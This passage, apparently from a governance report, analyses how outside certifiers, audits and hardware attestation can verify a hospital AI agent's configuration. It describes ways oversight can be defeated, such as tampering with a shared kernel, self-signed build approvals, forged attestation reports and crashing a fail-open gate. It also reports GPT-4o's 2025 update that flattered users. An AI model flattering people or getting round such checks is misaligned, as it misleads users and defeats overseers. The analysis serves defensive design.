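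### The hospital's server, level by level

Suppose instead that the agent runs in a virtual machine in an outside data centre. The vendor's engineers have root access to it, meaning full administrator rights, and the hospital's engineers edit the prompt. The data-centre company runs the hardware and the hypervisor. An outside auditor runs the verifier on its own computers, and has installed a measuring program next to the agent. The lists then look like this:

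| Level | What the agent and the engineers can change (W) | What the verdict depends on (D) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | The agent's process, prompt, tools and dose filter | The measuring program's process | No overlap, because the agent has no permission to write to the measuring program |
| Privilege | The virtual machine's kernel, through root access | The same kernel, which supplies the measuring program's data | Overlap. Repair: move the measuring program to a separate virtual machine with read-only access |
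| Machine | The virtual machine's disk and start-up settings | The hypervisor, firmware, processor and TPM | No overlap while only the data-centre company can change these |
| Signing keys | The hospital's build system | A key in the build system that signs approved hashes | Overlap. Repair: require signatures from the pharmacists and the auditor, each with their own key |
| Supply chain | Updates to the model and serving code | The makers of the processor, compiler and verifier software | No overlap, but the auditor uses the same make of processor |

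A hospital that stopped testing after the process level would have missed the first overlap. The agent cannot tamper with the measuring program, but the vendor's engineers can alter the kernel that both run on to hide a missing dose filter.

The second overlap can cause a failure without an attacker, because the build system both hashes each new version of the prompt and signs the hash as approved. When the engineer cuts the line about kidney function, the build system approves the shortened prompt within minutes, and every later check passes. The repair requires both the pharmacists and the auditor to sign any new hash. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) recommends a similar arrangement for approving AI agents' actions, in which independent authorities each use their own credentials and no single approval is enough.

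The hospital then has to repeat the test. The separate virtual machine makes the hypervisor more important, so the hospital confirms that no engineer has an account on it. The pharmacists' signing computer is new to D, and the hospital's engineers may well administer it. If they do, they could forge the pharmacists' signature but not the auditor's, so they still could not approve a prompt alone.

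The data-centre company can also change the agent, through the hypervisor, but the hospital has chosen to trust the company. If the hospital hadn't, the company would count as one of the parties who control the agent, and the test would fail at the machine level unless a TEE kept the company out.

### What an overlap costs

In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 server starts followed tampering, and an outside check that the tampering could not reach left a risk of about 0.2% in the servers that passed. Now suppose that 20% of the tampering also reaches the certifier, perhaps through the build system. Those 20 servers all pass. Of the other 80, 2% pass, or 1.6 on average. With the 891 intact servers that pass, this gives:

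P(tampered | pass) = 21.6 / (21.6 + 891) ≈ 0.024

The remaining risk is now about 2.4%, more than ten times as high. More generally, if c is the share of tampering that reaches the certifier and q is the share of other tampering that the check misses, tampered servers pass at this rate:

c + (1 − c) × q

With c at 20%, even a perfect check (q = 0) would reduce the risk only from 2.4% to 2.2%. Cutting c to 5% while keeping the old check would reduce the risk to about 0.8%. The hospital should therefore remove overlaps before paying for a more sensitive check. These figures are invented, and a real hospital would need to estimate c from its own incidents and tests.

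A second certifier that the same tampering can reach doesn't help much either. With k such certifiers, the q in the formula becomes qᵏ, which soon approaches zero, but c doesn't change. Ghanem and Al-Bander use the same formula for auditors that share components with the system they audit, adapting a method reliability engineers use for common-cause failures. In one of their examples, each auditor misses 10% of faults, and they assume that 90% of those misses come from shared components. However many auditors the hospital added, up to 9% of faults would escape all of them. If the system and a single auditor failed independently, only 1% would escape both.

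### When one model judges another

A certifier that only compares hashes has no learned judgement in common with the agent. But the hospital may also want a language model to review a proposed prompt change before anyone approves the new hash. If the reviewer resembles the agent's model, it may overlook the same dangerous omission.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded another, it gave too much credit to models weaker than itself, especially related ones, because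 it marked a wrong answer correct if it would have made the same mistake.

Using several models helps less than the number of votes suggests. A common estimate of how many independent votes a panel is worth is:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If ρ is zero, every vote counts in full. If ρ is 0.5, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most two independent votes.

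*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected from independent judges. The panel's unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, which makes them useful evidence, but unanimous answers from independent judges of the same ability would have been right almost every time.

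Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was over 90% accurate on one standard test, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three count as only about 1.4 independent votes. Adding weaker open models to a panel of six leading ones doubled its effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel was less accurate on that test than the three leading models, at 91.5% compared with 93.3%. A hospital may therefore have to trade independence against accuracy.

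Changing the type of judge may not be enough. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper, faster kind of model built for such judgements, and found that the errors of the two kinds were correlated too. The data could not establish why, but possible explanations were shared training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the human raters.

Sion and April report contrary evidence. They had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write small programs and tests for them, then measured how many of 46 planted faults the tests caught. The builder's own tests caught 85.1%. A second copy of the same model, which had not seen the builder's conversation or tests, caught 95.4%. GPT-5.5, from a different company, caught 85.1%. With only one pair of models, the difference might reflect ability rather than family. Still, starting without the builder's context helped even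 when the model was the same, and changing the supplier brought no improvement by itself.

The hospital can use a model's review of a prompt change to supplement the pharmacists' tests, provided the model doesn't see the engineer's justification first. The review should not replace the hash comparison. If three models agree that a change is harmless, the hospital should give their agreement much less weight than it would give three independent opinions.

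### Who certifies the certifier?

If the agent needs an outside certifier, the certifier would seem to need one too, and so on. Birkholz and colleagues allow a relying party to require the verifier to provide evidence about itself before accepting its results, but something then has to judge that evidence. The chain stops at the root of trust, which people accept on its manufacturer's word.

Thomas and colleagues ask "who will appraise the appraiser?" and suggest that manual inspection may be enough. They would run the appraiser on a dedicated machine and restart it regularly, with an administrator checking the hashes of its programs each time. This is practical because the appraiser is a small program that compares hashes, which a person can reasonably inspect, unlike the billions of numbers in a model.

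The regress doesn't defeat the design, because the certifier doesn't have to be infallible. The earlier figures show that occasional faults of its own are much less dangerous than failures that coincide with tampering. With a 20% overlap, an intruder controls the certifier on 20 of the 1,000 starts, and someone has tampered with the agent on all 20. Suppose instead that the certifier passes everything on 20 starts for reasons unrelated to the agent. On average, only two of those starts would involve a tampered server. About 4 tampered servers would pass instead of 21.6, and the remaining risk would be 0.4% instead of 2.4%.

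Certifiers also have faults. In Sion and April's experiment, the software that ran the verifier's tests called some of them without the inputs they needed, so those tests failed on every program, even correct ones. This explained 282 of the 323 verifier tests that had seemed invalid. The fault was found because the builder, an AI agent that could dispute results but not change the tests, rejected the complaints against its code. A hospital's vendor should have the same right to dispute results, since disjointness prevents it from altering a verdict but still lets it show that the verdict is wrong.

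### A gate in the system's own path

A different objection is that an outside certifier may be too far removed from the system's outputs to prevent harm. Al Shehri (2026) argues in *Beyond Model-Centric AI* for a governance gate inside the AI system, between the model's output and its release. The gate scores each output on its format, its recorded origins and statistical signs of unreliability, then releases it, blocks it or sends it for further treatment. In a test on credit-card fraud data, outside monitoring detected the same errors as the gate but prevented none, because it acted after release. The gate stopped 99% of requests whose data differed severely from the training data, but only 2% of those whose data differed mildly.

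This is a good argument for putting enforcement in the path, but the agent's operators don't need to control that enforcement. The hospital's ordering system is already in the path, because every draft passes through it before reaching a doctor. It can refuse drafts until it has a valid verdict from the auditor, and the agent's engineers need no access to that system.

Al Shehri assumes that the components feeding the gate have not been compromised, and names three attacks the gate cannot detect. A compromised model service can report false confidence in a wrong answer, a compromised pipeline can supply the hash of a model that did not produce the output, and an attacker can craft an input that looks ordinary but leads to a wrong answer. To counter the false hash, Al Shehri recommends signing each record where the pipeline produces it, but does not test the idea. The signature would help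 only if the attacker could not use the signing key.

Al Shehri describes two policies for when the gate is unavailable: "fail-open", which lets outputs go out unchecked, and "fail-closed", which blocks them. Under fail-open, anyone who can crash the gate or cut its network connection can get an unapproved output released, so the network cable would belong in D after all.

A gate inside the system can pass the two-list test against some attackers. *Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors* (McCann, 2026) describes a platform for AI workflows that refuses to load any component without a signed certificate. The certificate shows that the component can call only functions from an approved list, none of which can open a file or contact a network. The component therefore cannot reach the gate, even though both run on the same platform. McCann lists five parts of the platform that must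 work correctly for this guarantee to hold. If W contains only what component developers can change, the gate is disjoint from W and passes the test. If W also contains what the platform's operator can change, the gate fails, because the operator can replace it.

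## Choosing whose signature to rely on

The two-list test can show that nobody who controls the hospital's agent can reach the certifier's signing key. But the organisation that holds the key might still want the agent to pass, or might know too little to judge it. So the hospital also has to choose a signer, and it can ask what each candidate sees, what they would gain by passing a system that should fail, and what a thief could do with their key.

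| Signer | What it can see | What it gains from a false pass | What a thief could do with its key |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI provider | The model, its training and usually its serving code | It avoids an outage, a complaint or a lost contract | Approve any version of the agent for every customer |
| Chip maker | The hardware's design, but not which prompt is right | Little from one hospital, though it wants its chips to look secure | Imitate one machine with a key from one processor, or any machine with the maker's own root key |
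| Cloud operator | The building, the servers and the evidence they produce | It keeps the customer and can hide its own faults | Forge verdicts for every customer that accepts them |
| Certificate authority | The evidence that others send it | Fees, and good relations with the companies it certifies | Issue certificates to false machines until someone revokes them |
| Auditor or regulator | Whatever a contract or a law lets it inspect | An auditor keeps a client, and a regulator avoids a dispute | Approve a bad configuration, perhaps for a whole market |
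| Rival state | Hashes and a few agreed facts | Nothing, though it may gain from a false alarm or from stealing secrets | Clear a violator in that state's name |

The AI provider and the cloud operator see the most of the system, but they also gain the most from a pass. The hospital can still use their signatures where their interests match its own. For example, OPAQUE, a company that runs AI inside protected hardware, has published a standard for companies that send their models to customers' machines. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, a model's weights stay encrypted until the customer's machine meets conditions that the model's builder has signed. The builder has good reason to check the machine carefully, because a false pass could expose its weights. But it loses nothing directly if the machine starts without the hospital's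 dose filter, so the hospital needs someone else's signature to confirm that the filter is there.

A chip maker has little reason to favour one hospital's vendor. Its processor can sign the measurements, but the chip maker doesn't know which prompt the pharmacists approved. Sokolov accepts that hardware attestation shifts trust without removing the need for it. The hospital still has to trust the chip maker's endorsements, and trust that whoever judges the measurements is independent.

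### A certificate authority working with a cloud company

By default, the cloud operator often checks the attestation evidence from its own machines. Google Cloud, for example, runs an attestation service that checks evidence from machines in its cloud and issues signed claims that other services can rely on. *The role of trust as a service in confidential computing*, an opinion piece published by TechRadar, objects that confidential computing is supposed to put the infrastructure provider outside the trust boundary, and that a provider that handles attestation is still inside it.

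Google Cloud has acknowledged that customers in regulated industries, including healthcare, may need a verifier separate from the company that runs the machines. It added a service from Intel as an alternative. With this service, Intel judges the evidence instead of Google, but on a server with an Intel processor, Intel also made the chip that produced the evidence.

Another option is DigiCert, a certificate authority (a company that vouches for who holds a public key) best known for website certificates. In June it announced plans to attest that machines and workloads in Google's cloud are authentic and have not been tampered with (DigiCert, 2026). It calls itself a "neutral third-party root of trust".

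DigiCert is a separate company with its own keys, so an intruder who steals Google's attestation key cannot sign as DigiCert. How much this helps the hospital depends on what DigiCert does before it signs. DigiCert might check the processor's signed report itself and compare the measurements with the hospital's reference values. Or it might certify a key that Google holds and uses to sign its own verdicts, in which case anyone who stole that key could issue false verdicts that trace back to DigiCert. DigiCert mentions signatures, certificates and identity validation, which would fit either arrangement.

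Some invented figures show the difference. Suppose that in a given year there is a 1% chance of someone forging Google's signature, a 1% chance of someone forging DigiCert's, and a 0.5% chance of someone forging the processor's reports. A hospital that relies on Google alone faces a risk of about 1.5%. If it requires both signatures, and DigiCert checks the processor's report itself, a thief needs both keys or a forged processor report:

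0.01 × 0.01 + 0.005 ≈ 0.5%

If DigiCert only certifies Google's key, the risk stays at about 1.5%. The better arrangement still leaves a risk of at least 0.5%, because both companies would accept a forged processor report.

DigiCert also has a business relationship with Google, whose machines it vouches for. The two companies developed the service together over a year, and a Google product director praised it in the same announcement. DigiCert presents the service as a complement to Google's own attestation and did not say who pays for it. Before relying on it, the hospital should ask who pays, who supplies the reference values, whether DigiCert receives the processor's report directly, and whether Google could end the service after an unfavourable verdict. DigiCert is more independent of Google than Google's own service is, but the hospital needs those answers before calling it neutral.

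### Whether an organisation can certify itself

The vendor could offer to run an honest internal check so that the hospital doesn't need an outside one. In *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, a philosophical preprint, Sawaf (2026) argues that no internal check can count as governance, however well it works, because governing requires one party to exercise authority over another. Similarly, a football match has no referee if one of the teams referees it.

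Sawaf also argues that an AI system can't verify that its own checking is sound. Even if it checks its outputs against its own written principles and catches every harmful one, anything that made its behaviour drift could make its judgement drift too. Sawaf writes that self-evaluation is reliable only if the evaluator is plainly independent of what it evaluates, as a thermostat is of a room, or if the two fail for unrelated reasons. This is the same problem of shared failure that Oswal and Cadeddu found in checks inside an agent's process, extended to the company that runs the agent.

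Other fields have accepted this principle, usually after serious failures. Sawaf cites the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which required financial auditors to be independent after earlier arrangements failed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates clinical-trial data itself, so a drug's manufacturer cannot approve its own product. Sawaf finds the same separation in bank supervision under the Basel III rules, in courts independent of the executive, and in the licensing of doctors and engineers.

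These precedents support a narrower conclusion than Sawaf draws. Drug makers run the trials that the FDA reviews. Companies prepare their own accounts and pay the auditors who examine them. The Basel rules let some banks calculate part of their capital requirements with their own models, once a supervisor has approved them. In each case an insider produces the evidence and an outsider judges it, which is also how RATS divides the work between attester and verifier. So the precedents are a good reason to have someone other than the vendor give the verdict, but they don't show that the vendor should stop running tests and keeping records.

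The word "incoherent" also understates what an internal check can achieve. In an earlier calculation, a check inside the agent's own process cut the share of altered servers among those that passed from 10% to 2.6%. Sawaf would not dispute a figure like that. He grants that an internal mechanism might catch most harmful outputs and respond faster than any outsider, but argues that outsiders have no independent way to confirm that it did.

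People who favour internal oversight reply that only company insiders can watch the model work, and that an outsider with less access will miss more. Sawaf agrees that overseers need access but denies that they have to be insiders, since FDA reviewers and financial auditors examine companies' internal records from outside. Sawaf proposes a separate layer between the AI system and its users, under an authority that the operator doesn't control. The layer would see each prompt before the system receives it and each output before it takes effect.

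This reply is incomplete. Sawaf writes that serious oversight has to reach the model's reasoning, but the proposed layer monitors only inputs and outputs. Sawaf leaves the technical design to a later paper. The operator would also have to send all its traffic through the layer, and might refuse without a legal order. The proposal could therefore depend on the provider's cooperation, which is Sawaf's main complaint about existing rules.

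But the access objection is much weaker for attestation. An auditor can confirm that today's weights match the approved ones by comparing two hashes, without seeing the weights. Deep access matters earlier, when someone decides whether to approve the configuration.

### What auditors can see and who pays them

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how outsiders could get that deeper access at the companies building the most capable AI systems. Auditors would examine model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power and governance records, and would interview staff. To protect trade secrets, a few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system might summarise material too sensitive to share directly. That system would also have to pass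 the separation test, because a company that controlled it could control the summary.

Brundage and colleagues grade the confidence that an audit can provide on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to reach this level soon.
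- AAL-3 takes fewer of the company's claims for granted and covers more of its systems and processes. It is not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.
- AAL-4 would let auditors rule out any deception by the company that could materially change the findings. It isn't feasible yet either.

Even a good audit today cannot rule out that the company deceived its auditors. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, the proposal describes its top audit level as "treaty-grade", which suggests that it is far from a commercial engagement. A hospital that receives an audit report should check the audit's level before treating the approved configuration as safe.

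An auditor with access still isn't independent if the company can choose another one next year. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they want standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor. People moving between audit firms and AI companies would have to observe a cooling-off period. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees company auditors in the United States, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. They call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, but have not settled on an alternative.

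Brundage's own institute, AVERI, shows how hard it is to find funding unconnected to the industry. The Decoder reports that it had raised $7.5 million by its launch, partly from employees of leading AI companies. An auditor should disclose such donations, even though they don't come from the companies themselves and the donors may well want stricter scrutiny.

### When EU law accepts a provider's own assessment

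The European Union's AI Act requires outside assessment for some high-risk systems and accepts the provider's own assessment for many others. Where an outsider takes part, it is usually a notified body, an independent organisation that national authorities have approved to assess products. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out three routes:

- For most high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as hiring, education and credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system and no notified body takes part.
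- For biometric systems, the provider may choose between its own assessment and a notified body if it has fully applied the relevant EU standards or common specifications. If no suitable standard or specification exists, or the provider has applied only part of the standard, it must use a notified body.
- For AI in products that existing EU safety laws already cover, the provider follows the procedure in those laws.

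If the hospital were in the EU and its agent counted as a medical device, the third route would probably apply. The EU amended this route in July 2026, and *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) provides the new text. A manufacturer doesn't have to use an outside assessor just because it adds a high-risk AI component. If the product's own safety law lets the manufacturer do without one, it can do so only after applying standards or specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

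None of these rules applies to high-risk systems yet. According to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products.

Where the law requires a notified body, the provider can normally choose which one, and Brundage and colleagues want to stop this kind of shopping. There are two exceptions. For biometric systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, a public authority does the notified body's job. The second exception, added by the 2026 amendments, covers certain systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission's AI Office is responsible for any outside assessment these systems need and entrusts the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf. The provider still pays that body directly,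 but the Commission can withdraw the work if the body does it badly. Products under existing safety laws, such as medical devices, fall outside this arrangement.

The amendments also weaken Sawaf's May 2026 claim that the Act reaches AI systems through their providers' reports and has no reach once a provider stops cooperating. The July text allows the AI Office to inspect the providers it supervises, remotely or on site, and to order them to hand over information, with fines for incorrect answers. Sawaf wants every output to be seen as it happens. Inspectors would still not be able to do that, but they would not depend on voluntary reports.

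The Commission can require notified bodies to assess uses where providers now assess themselves. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The present division is therefore partly a judgement about resources, so it shouldn't reassure the hospital that self-assessment is reliable. Under either route, the hospital still needs attestation to know whether its server holds the version that was assessed.

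### When the hardware root fails

An auditor, a certificate authority and a cloud operator may all base their verdicts on a report that a processor signed. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published several attacks on the hardware that produces these reports. The attacks require physical access to the machine, so a remote intruder could not carry them out alone.

The TEE.fail attack, from October 2025, affects recent server processors from both main suppliers, Intel and AMD. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as affected. SecurityWeek reports that the attack also works against AMD's SEV-SNP, the protection that Thomas and colleagues hoped to use for their measuring program. It also reports that the attack breaks attestation for Nvidia's graphics chips, which depends on a protected virtual machine on the main processor. According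 to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the researchers forged an attestation report containing nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level.

Intel and AMD both responded that their products are not meant to withstand physical attacks of this kind, and AMD planned no firmware updates. They had said the same about Battering RAM, an attack on older platforms. SecurityWeek reported at the time that Intel also urged customers to protect their machines physically.

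DDRop followed in September 2026 and affects Intel's TDX and SGX as well as AMD's SEV-SNP. On TDX, the researchers took full control of protected virtual machines and could forge attestation reports, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. The effect on SEV-SNP was more limited. Intel and AMD acknowledged the findings and again placed the attack outside their threat models. The researchers said no simple software patch could fix the vulnerability.

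AMD has repaired other flaws. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announced fixes in December 2025 for an attack that also required physical access, even though AMD considered it out of scope. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reported in 2026 that a malicious cloud company could use another flaw, without physical access, to read and alter protected memory and forge attestation reports. In *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, AMD treated this as a vulnerability and scheduled fixes. A hospital can therefore reduce the risk by refusing reports from machines with outdated firmware. Against TEE.fail and DDRop, it has to rely on whoever guards the machine.

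The hospital had hoped that the TEE would protect the agent from the data-centre company. The chip still limits what the company's software can do, but a technician who can open the server may be able to defeat it. A hospital that rents its server can't follow Intel's advice to protect machines physically, because the data-centre company controls the building. To rely on the chip maker's signature, the hospital must therefore also rely on the data-centre company to keep the server physically secure.

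The verifier also cannot tell from a valid signature whether the key was authorised or extracted by an attacker, as Help Net Security notes. It can reject a key once the key's maker has revoked it, but somebody has to discover the theft first. The hospital can limit the damage by having its verifier accept reports only from the specific processors it rents. A thief who extracted a key from another machine of the same model then could not use it to impersonate the hospital's server. This doesn't help if the thief had access to the hospital's own server.

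Attestation can also fail without a forged report. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reported in July 2026 that a client could verify a genuine server and still send its data to a compromised machine. The problem affected real systems, including one Meta uses for WhatsApp. Researchers and Germany's federal cybersecurity agency have questioned whether confidential computing can give a country real control over its data if the country still has to trust a foreign hardware maker.

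### Verification without a common trusted chip

This problem would be most severe for countries that agreed to limit AI. Suppose two rival states promise to run only AI systems that have passed an agreed safety test. Each would need to know which systems the other runs, as the hospital does, but neither would trust a chip that the other could have altered. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines six kinds of evidence that such states could combine. Security features inside AI chips could reveal the most about what the chips do, but they depend on suppliers that one side may distrust. Network taps, which copy data passing between chips, and sensors for quantities such as power use could be added to existing data centres. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work.

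A working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explains how some of these could work together. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, calls the state that owns the data centre the prover and the state that checks it the verifier. The system would work as follows:

1. Network taps record the work that passes through the prover's AI servers and compute a hash of each record.
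2. The verifier receives only the signed hashes. The prover keeps the records, which contain customers' data and trade secrets. Each hash is a commitment, because the prover can no longer change the record without causing a mismatch.
3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the prover must load the matching records into an isolated computing environment.
4. That environment runs the selected work again and compares the results. It releases only an answer in an agreed form, for example whether an approved model did the work.

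Several simple devices from different suppliers compute the same hashes, so the two sides do not need to trust any one digital chip. A disagreement between the devices would expose a faulty or malicious one. The prover also receives a copy of everything the taps send out, so it can check that they aren't leaking its secrets.

Re-running a random sample is far cheaper than re-running everything. If a fraction f of the recorded jobs breaks the rules and the verifier checks k of them at random, its chance of finding at least one violation is:

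1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If one job in every 1,000 is forbidden, checking 3,000 jobs at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one forbidden job, however many million jobs the data centre ran. Cankaya argues that this is enough to deter a state that wants its cheating to stay secret. Such a state will not cheat if the probability of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught is greater than the expected gain.

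That argument depends on the other side treating a mismatch as proof of cheating. A random hardware error can also produce a mismatch, and a cheater could blame every mismatch on such an error. Cankaya therefore wants the two states to agree beforehand on a staged procedure for investigating mismatches. The prover would have to disclose more at each stage, until the states can tell an error from a deception. The draft doesn't yet specify that procedure.

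Random sampling also can't find a job that was never recorded. Cankaya would look for hidden work by accounting for the data centre's resources and monitoring it physically, and Baker and colleagues add that the states would have to search for undeclared data centres. People would have to inspect the cables and watch who enters the building, so this design depends on physical security, as the TEE does. Its advantage is that both sides can take part in the inspection.

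Nobody has shown that the whole system works. Cankaya's target is for it to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical methods until substantial further research is done. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could start sooner, though they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

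The hospital's auditor could borrow the idea of re-running samples. The vendor would commit to a hash of each chart, draft and model setting, and the auditor would re-run a few drafts each week on a separate copy of the approved agent. But a language model's output is often partly random, so even a faithful rerun may produce a different draft. Sokolov notes that repeating a draft exactly requires recording the random-number generator's state and fixing the numerical set-up, since graphics chips can round the same calculation differently.

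### What zero-knowledge proofs cost

A zero-knowledge proof would let the prover show mathematically that it followed the rules without handing over its records. Cankaya keeps this as a fallback in case the proofs become practical. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang summarised the available systems in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. One, ZKML, takes about an hour to prove that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, produced a given output. A faster one, zkLLM, can prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. VeriLoRA needs about 250 seconds to prove a single step of fine-tuning on a model of the same size.

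At these speeds, the hospital could not wait for a proof before showing each draft to a doctor. It could ask for proofs of a few randomly chosen drafts afterward, but only if the agent used a model of that size or smaller, and leading models are much larger.

Training is harder to prove because it involves millions of steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate from Baker and colleagues that current methods would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. Current proofs also rely on exact arithmetic, but graphics chips round their results, so a proof covers a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed.

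Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving selected steps of the original calculation. Before training begins, the company publishes a commitment to the model's design, its training data and its initial weights, w₀:

h = H(H(design) ‖ MerkleRoot(data) ‖ MerkleRoot(w₀))

H is a hash function. A Merkle root is a single hash that covers a large collection. It is built by hashing the items in pairs, then hashing those results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. The company can later show that an item belongs to the collection by revealing a short chain of hashes, about 20 for a million items. During training, the company also commits to intermediate results. When an auditor challenges a step, the company repeats it and produces a proof that the values match the commitments and that a random selection of the calculations is correct.

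Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, or $2–10 million on a $100 million run. Most of the extra cost comes from making the chips' calculations exactly repeatable, which slowed training by 1.6–8.2% in tests on a much smaller model. The estimate excludes the cost of generating the proofs and assumes auditors would challenge only some of the steps, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier figure of 500,000. The researchers think a working prototype is about three years away and list 13 problems to solve first. Their design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their parameters for each word, both of which are now common in leading systems.

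The network taps would still be needed alongside the proofs. A company could invent a training run, compute consistent commitments for it and prove every step correctly, while its chips trained a different model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore want auditors to own the taps that record traffic between the servers, so that the company has to prove facts about the run that actually took place.

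## Deciding what the sealed configuration contains

Whoever signs the seal for the hospital's agent needs an exact list of what the seal covers. A model name or version number isn't enough, because the provider can change the software without changing either.

### Why a model's name is not enough

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, study this problem for AI systems that people use over the internet. They define a resolution as a mapping from an identifier, such as a model name, to a configuration:

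r : I → S ∪ {⊥}

Here I is the set of identifiers, S is the set of possible configurations, and ⊥ means that the identifier does not resolve to anything. A file's hash resolves to one file, while a model name resolves to whatever the provider is running when the request arrives.

An identifier i has referential stability over a context C if every observation c in that context leads to the same configuration s:

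r(i; c) = s for every c in C

The context can be a period, a country, a group of users or a combination of these. A model name might be stable for an afternoon but not for a year.

A claim about a system is bound if the identifier it uses for the system is stable wherever people will use the claim and can be traced to an actual configuration. Otherwise the claim is unbound. Suppose the pharmacists recorded only that "the agent running GPT-4o" drafts safe doses. This could be true of the system they tested, but nobody could tell from the name whether it applies to today's system.

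OpenAI's GPT-4o changed in this way in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company rolled out an update in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the harm, then spent about 24 hours restoring the earlier model. Within five days, the name GPT-4o covered at least three configurations: the old model, the new one, and the new one with a different prompt. OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that researchers who had evaluated GPT-4o a few days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied.

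Some providers offer a more precise identifier. One of OpenAI's older interfaces returns a `system_fingerprint` field with each response, which the company says identifies the configuration that served the request. Ristea and Mavroudis tested it between 11 March and 10 May 2026. They sent one fixed prompt in batches of 100, using the same account and settings throughout, and collected 69,600 observations across six model names. Four of the names were dated snapshots, which users commonly treat as fixed versions.

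| Model name requested | Different fingerprints | Share of the most common one |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 77 | 14.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4.1 | 223 | 7.2% |

Ristea and Mavroudis concluded that none of the six snapshots was stable enough to support a claim about a particular system. Even the most stable one returned 37 fingerprints.

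The test shows that a customer can't use the field to confirm that nothing important has changed. The snapshot's behaviour did not necessarily change 37 times, though. OpenAI has not published exactly what the values mean, and two of them might come from servers that differ trivially. Ristea and Mavroudis define a name as unstable only if the configurations behind it differ materially, and outsiders can't judge that from the field. OpenAI has since marked the field as deprecated, and its newer interface omits it.

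### Attestation by the provider or fingerprinting from outside

Attestation is one of two remedies that Ristea and Mavroudis compare. The provider runs the model in a TEE, commits to the weights and serving configuration at the start, and signs each output with a key tied to that environment. Any change to the committed configuration produces a different report, even if the provider has tuned the new system to behave like the old one. However, the provider has to cooperate, and the method fails if the provider controls the whole attestation process. Ristea and Mavroudis also write that the key management needed at commercial scale doesn't yet exist for AI. That may be too pessimistic, since Microsoft already sells a service of this kind, and *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) mentions similar efforts at OpenAI and Anthropic.

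The alternative is behavioural fingerprinting, in which an outsider, without the provider's cooperation, sends the same questions repeatedly and watches for a change in the answers. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) takes each fingerprint from 800 short requests. In its tests, the next hourly fingerprint revealed a change of model family, model version, serving software or numerical precision. A small change in temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is, took 18 fingerprints to detect.

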